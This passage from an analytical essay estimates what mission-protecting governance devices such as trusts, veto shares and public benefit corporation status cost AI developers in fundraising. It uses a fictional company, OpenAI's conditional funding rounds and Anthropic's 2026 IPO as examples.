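Each device that closes a route also limits what shareholders can gain or control. A veto share can block a sale that would have made them money, and a foundation with most of the votes can keep a chief executive they want to replace. Investors may respond by paying less for shares, not investing or asking for something in return. An AI developer may need tens of billions of dollars a year, so even slightly worse terms could be expensive.

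### What a lower share price costs

Investors in a private company usually negotiate over its pre-money value, meaning what it is worth before their money arrives. An investor who puts in *I* at a pre-money value of *V* gets this fraction of the company:

*I* / (*V* + *I*)

If Quillon, the fictional AI developer, raises $10 billion at a pre-money value of $100 billion, it sells 10/110, or 9.1 percent, of its equity. If investors dislike its lock and value the company at only $90 billion, it sells 10/100, or 10 percent.

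Suppose the investors are wrong and Quillon is worth $100 billion with the lock in place. The extra 0.9 percent they receive comes from the existing holders and is worth $1 billion. A 10 percent discount costs those holders about 1 percent of the company because they sell only a small part of it at the low price.

| Discount because of the lock | Pre-money value | Share of Quillon sold for $10 billion | Cost to existing holders |
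|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | 9.1% | None |
| 2% | $98 billion | 9.3% | $0.2 billion |
| 5% | $95 billion | 9.5% | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | $90 billion | 10.0% | $1.0 billion |
| 20% | $80 billion | 11.1% | $2.2 billion |

If the investors are right that the lock will reduce Quillon's profits by $10 billion in today's money, the existing holders lose the whole $10 billion even if they never sell a share. That is a cost of the mission itself, not of raising money, and founders who want the mission have presumably accepted it.

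The financing cost grows with the amount a company raises. If Quillon sold 9.1 percent of the company in each of five rounds, its original holders would be left with 62 percent. At 10 percent per round, they would be left with 59 percent. The same discount would barely affect a profitable software company that never sells new stock.

### Costs that don't show up in the price

Some governance terms rule out certain investors at any price. From 2017 to 2023, the company behind the S&P 500 barred companies with more than one class of stock from joining the index, so funds that track it could not buy them. Losing a group of buyers hurts most when there are few others. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted in June 2026 that most large investors would in effect buy all the big AI companies. If so, few would leave one out over its governance.

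Investors can also attach conditions, such as a right to get their money back or a revenue target the company must reach before the next payment. These conditions can let a company announce a high valuation while giving investors protection they would otherwise have got from a lower one. Outsiders may never see the contract.

A lock can also cost stockholders a takeover premium, the control premium a buyer pays for the whole company. In 2022 Elon Musk bought Twitter for 38 percent more than its share price just before he disclosed his stake. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Twitter's directors could not have refused such a high offer just because they distrusted Musk with a public forum (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A PBC's directors have more room to refuse, which helps protect the mission but can deprive stockholders who want to sell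 of the premium.

The expected loss is roughly the chance that the lock prevents a takeover multiplied by the premium the buyer would have paid. For a small developer with a 25 percent chance of losing a 40 percent premium, the expected loss is 10 percent of the share price. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, it is close to zero because hardly anybody could afford to buy the company.

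The remaining drawback is that waiting for consent delays fundraising. If Quillon's guardian needs 60 days to consider a share issue, and the company spends $1 billion a month more than it earns, Quillon has to keep an extra $2 billion in the bank to cover the wait. Poolside had only six weeks to raise $2 billion, so a 60-day wait would have made it miss its deadline. Quillon's model lock reduces this problem by requiring consent only for new voting stock, so the company can sell non-voting stock without waiting.

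### OpenAI's conditional money

Investors have attached conditions to OpenAI's structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports at the time said that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. Debt, unlike stock, has to be repaid, and OpenAI was losing about $5 billion that year, so it could not easily have repaid investors without raising more money, perhaps from others with similar demands.

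At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI was to receive $10 billion at first and $30 billion later in the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, SoftBank could cut the later payment to $10 billion, halving the round to $20 billion.

The conditions gave OpenAI's managers a strong argument with the nonprofit's board and the attorneys general, because refusing the restructuring would have cost the company $20 billion. A contract can therefore put pressure on a lock's guardians even if they didn't sign it. The managers had also agreed to the deadline, and a company that wants its structure changed may not fight hard against a condition requiring it.

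But investors did not insist on ending the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit still chose every director after the October 2025 recapitalization, and SoftBank paid the rest of its commitment by the end of the year.

The recapitalization did remove the caps on investors' profits and give them ordinary stock. This suggests that investors cared more about the caps than about who appointed the board, probably because a cap takes money directly from them if the company does very well. A drafter should be wary of citing OpenAI's conditions as the price of nonprofit control. They show that investors would not keep funding a structure that combined capped profits with a nonprofit running the business, but not what investors would have charged for either feature alone.

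OpenAI has since raised far larger sums, including the $122 billion round of March 2026, with the foundation's appointment right and the safety clause in place. These provisions may have had a financial cost, but they did not keep investors away.

### Anthropic's fundraising

Anthropic's trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board when the company raised $65 billion in May 2026. Anthropic said its $965 billion valuation included the new money, so investors got 6.7 percent of the company. Nobody can tell from the price whether the lock lowered the valuation, but if it cut the pre-money value by 10 percent, from $1 trillion to $900 billion, it cost the existing holders about $6.5 billion.

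Anthropic went public that November with both the trust and the founders' share in place. It priced the stock at $83 a share, above the expected range, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced an initial offering of 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion. A private sale to seven technology companies added $26 billion, bringing the total to about $107 billion. The banks underwriting the offering then used an option to buy more stock, which brought the total to $119.5 billion. About $2 billion went to existing stockholders who sold shares, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after expenses.

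These are very large sums for a company whose public investors have almost no control. After November 2026, it would be hard to argue that a trust with the right to elect directors prevents a company from raising money on a large scale.

The valuation could still have included a discount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) noted that $1.5 trillion was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. The lock probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because investors had known about the trust for three years. OpenAI had also lowered the valuation it was seeking, to $1.25 trillion, which suggests investors had become more cautious about AI companies in general.

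The first days of trading are no more informative about the lock's cost. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day, 17 percent above the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It fell more than 8 percent the next day, to $88.91, though the trust had not changed. That drop is larger than most plausible estimates of the lock's cost.

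Anthropic was also in an unusually strong position to refuse demands. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the IPO, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. An investor who wanted the trust removed could not threaten to let the company run out of money. A young developer with six months of cash might get much worse terms for the same lock.

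Investors were also pricing a weaker lock than the trust's four board seats suggest. One of those seats also needs approval from a board committee, and Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control it. That could partly reassure an investor worried about trustees sacrificing profits, so the price may be weak evidence of what a fully independent majority would cost.

### Selling stock without votes

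Anthropic's Class N stock lets it raise money from large partners without giving them votes. The seven buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A stock, which has votes.

This is imperfect evidence that a Class A vote is worth nothing. One would expect roughly that result, because the founders' 50.1 percent decides every general stockholder vote. The evidence is imperfect because the suppliers kept the resale value of voting stock, since Class N shares usually gain votes when sold. The suppliers also do a great deal of business with Anthropic and might have paid extra to stay close to it.

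Nearly half of the money in the private sale, from Google and AMD, was not new either. Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from it. AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and used AMD's chips.

Other supplier money has strict terms. Rijo found that Broadcom had agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of rent for computing equipment. The notes carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". If all $42 billion were outstanding, the higher rate would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out of the public version.

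The terms Rijo describes concern revenue, chips and repayment, not the trust. They look like ordinary protection for suppliers taking a large financial risk, and Anthropic might have had to accept them even without a mission lock. They can still weaken the mission, because delaying a model for six months of safety tests could make the company miss a revenue target and lose funding just when it needed the money. The trust would keep all its consent rights, but its directors would find caution much more expensive.

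### What investors knew about the risks

Anthropic's registration statement calls its governance structure "novel" and has a separate section on the structure's risks. In a warning about the founders, quoted by Lichtenberg, it says that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote or the election of directors. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts companies from some requirements for independent directors.

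Analysts saw governance as a risk before the IPO. Axios suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly if a dispute like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to that status again. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance but said the filing could lower the score to as little as 5.5 or raise it to as much as 8.5, the widest range in its scorecard. The unknowns included whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. The filing confirmed both, and investors still bought the stock.

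Governance was a small part of what investors had to consider. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The risks include the dispute with the Pentagon, possible nationalisation, and accidents that might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Investors put a single price on all of this and one of the fastest-growing businesses in history.

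### Evidence from founder-controlled companies

Companies with dual-class stock, which gives insiders more votes per share than the public, provide the largest body of evidence on how much less investors pay for shares when they give up control. Lichtenberg summarises data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41 percent of American IPOs had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

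Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies that went public with dual-class stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

The strongest companies can most easily demand founder control, so their success doesn't show that founder control is good for investors. A founder with a dozen eager investors can insist on ten votes a share. High returns after an IPO are also ambiguous evidence about the cost of raising money. If a stock beats the market for three years, the people who bought it at the IPO paid less than it turned out to be worth. Some of that difference could be a discount for weak voting rights, in which case the founders paid for their control by selling shares at a lower price.

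*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, compares the value of dual-class companies with that of similar single-class ones over time. The dual-class companies were worth more at IPO, but the advantage faded and became a discount after roughly six to nine years. A plausible explanation is that a founder's vision is worth most when the company is young, while the risk of an entrenched founder making bad decisions grows as it ages.

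In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies with and without a sunset. His staff examined 157 dual-class IPOs from the previous 15 years, nearly half of which gave insiders extra votes forever. The two groups had similar valuations soon after their IPOs, but seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent control traded at a significant discount to those with a sunset.

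If a mission lock follows the same pattern, a drafter can learn little from a successful IPO about the price investors will offer ten years later. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' share at Anthropic ends on a fixed date. However, a trust may not age as a founder does. Its mission could become obsolete, as a founder's strategy can. But its members change, own no stock and cannot pay themselves from the company's profits, so investors might reasonably see them as less likely than founders to run the company for their own benefit.

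### Evidence from public benefit corporations

The evidence on PBCs is more relevant but much thinner. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon studied early investments in PBCs from 2013 to 2019 and found that ordinary profit-seeking venture capital firms were funding them at significant rates. That is good evidence that PBC status doesn't prevent a company from raising venture capital, but it doesn't show whether those investors paid less than they would have for the same company in an ordinary form.

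Listed PBCs have public share prices, but there are too few of them to reliably detect a small discount. Dammann counted nineteen by the end of 2023. If a typical stock does about 50 percentage points better or worse than its benchmark in a given year, and the companies' results are independent, the average for nineteen companies would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. A study would need nearly 400 companies to reliably detect a 5 percent discount.

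They are also very different from AI developers. Ortutay lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, all much smaller than Anthropic. She adds that shareholders generally dislike the PBC form because it gives more power to the board. That may well be true, but investors can dislike a feature and still pay full price for a company that has it, as many buyers of founder-controlled technology stocks have shown.

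### Why nobody can isolate the price of a lock

An ideal test of a lock's cost would compare two companies that are identical except for the lock. But companies choose their locks, so those with locks also differ from those without in other ways. Founders who care about safety may attract unusually good researchers, or customers who trust them with confidential data. A lock can therefore raise a company's value in some ways and lower it in others, and the share price reflects only the total.

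Companies also combine locks, which makes it hard to isolate what each one costs. Anthropic's stockholders bought shares subject to a purpose clause, a trust and founder control. If they demanded a 5 percent discount, the founders' votes could account for all of it, in which case removing the trust would have saved nothing. OpenAI's rising valuation doesn't show the effect of any single change either, because its recapitalization changed the profit caps, the nonprofit's powers and Microsoft's rights together.

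The hardest problem is that investors price a lock by what they expect it to do, not by what the documents allow. If they think the trustees will never reject a profitable plan, they will pay full price even if the trustees have strong powers. A small discount could mean that investors don't mind the mission, or that they don't expect the trustees to enforce it. Anthropic's IPO therefore may not show that a binding lock is cheap, since a lock that nobody expected to bind would also have been cheap.

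A surprise veto could provide better evidence. If a listed AI company's guardian blocked a profitable product on a day with no other company news, the fall in the share price would give a rough estimate of what investors thought the lock would cost. The estimate would include both the profit lost on that product and the expected cost of future refusals, but it would separate the guardian's effect on the share price from that of the rest of the company. By December 2026 no such case had occurred at a listed AI developer.

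### A cost estimate for each device

The discounts below are judgements, not measurements. They apply to the price of newly issued shares and assume the company has several willing investors and plenty of cash.

| Device | Main cost | Likely discount | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian's consent to changes in its rights | Investors cannot abolish the guardian | 0–1% | Moderate; OpenAI raised very large sums with a similar right in place |
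| Veto share | Loss of a takeover premium | 0–2% at a very large company, 5–10% at a likely takeover target | Weak; mostly arithmetic |
| High or rising threshold | Slower correction of mistakes | Close to zero | Moderate; listed companies such as NVIDIA have them |
| Foundation with a voting majority | Investors cannot replace the board | 0–5% at first, perhaps 10% later | Moderate for founders' control, weak for foundations |
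| Purpose trust with all voting stock | No votes for any investor, and probably fewer buyers | 0–15% | Weak; Patagonia has not sold stock to the public |
| Consent by an outside authority | Delay, and fear of a refusal | 2–10% | Very weak; no large AI developer has tried it |
| Contract with the guardian | Legal disputes and some delay | 0–2% | Weak |

The estimate for a trust with all the votes has a wide range because the best comparison involves founders rather than trustees. In 2017 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sold only non-voting stock in its IPO. It raised $3.4 billion, and the price rose 44 percent on the first day. So investors will buy stock with no votes, at least from a fashionable company. But Snap's founders owned a lot of stock and would lose money if it fell. Trustees with no stock would not, so investors might pay less for the stock of a company they control.

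Outside consent is the hardest to price and may be the most expensive, because investors cannot predict what a panel will decide or how long it will take. A drafter can reduce the cost by limiting the panel to a few decisions that a company should rarely need to make, such as changing the purpose. If every share issue needs the panel's approval, investors face that uncertainty in every round.

The costs also overlap, so adding up the column would overstate the total. Anthropic's founders can already block any takeover with their 50.1 percent, so a separate trust veto over mergers would remove only the premiums from deals that the founders wanted and the trustees did not. A veto share is therefore one of the cheaper improvements for a founder-controlled company. It would cost more at a company whose investors can currently sell it without the founders' agreement.

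On these estimates, a 5 percent discount would cost Quillon's existing holders about half a billion dollars on a $10 billion round, or less than half a percent of the company. Founders who think a lock prevents serious harm should probably be willing to pay that. The larger danger is that no investor will offer money on acceptable terms when the company needs it.

### Would a downturn reveal higher costs?

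The best objection to these estimates is that nearly all the recent evidence comes from a boom. Investors who are afraid of missing the next trillion-dollar company may not read the charter closely. When money is scarce, they can choose among companies desperate for funding and demand changes that Anthropic could have easily refused in 2026.

Even the same discount would dilute existing holders more if the company's value fell. If Quillon were worth $30 billion instead of $100 billion and still needed $10 billion, it would sell 25 percent of the company without a discount. With a 20 percent discount for the lock, it would sell 10/34, or 29.4 percent. Existing holders would therefore give up an extra 4.4 percent of the company because of the lock, compared with 2 percent at the $100 billion valuation. The discount would probably also grow, because a stockholder in a struggling company has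 more reason to want the power to sell it, change its strategy or replace its managers.

Investors might also offer money only if the guardian gives up its rights. OpenAI's investors attached conditions to its structure in 2024 and 2025, when demand for AI stock was strong, so they would probably ask for at least as much in a slump. The guardian would lose the lock by agreeing, but if it refused, the company could fail and its models could go to a buyer with no mission. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and this choice would be a severe form of that test.

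A downturn wouldn't let past investors renegotiate their terms, though. People who bought Anthropic's stock in the IPO can sell it but cannot ask the company for their money back. The IPO proceeds and the cash that Mowshowitz reports add up to roughly $250 billion. Zinner reports that about $71 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, so the company could probably survive a bad year without raising money from new investors.

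It might not survive several. Anthropic's commitments total about $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. It made them expecting revenue to keep growing. In a slump, revenue could fall short, Google could withhold funding tied to its targets, and the company would need new money when investors had the most power to set terms.

The objection therefore seems right about companies that must keep raising money, and weaker for those that raise enough while capital is cheap. A company can prepare by settling the lock's terms before a large round, reserving the right to issue non-voting stock without the guardian's consent, and keeping enough cash to last through a bad year or two. Its charter could also forbid managers from signing any financing contract that penalises the company for keeping its lock. OpenAI had no such rule in 2025, and half of a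 $40 billion round depended on its restructuring by the end of the year.
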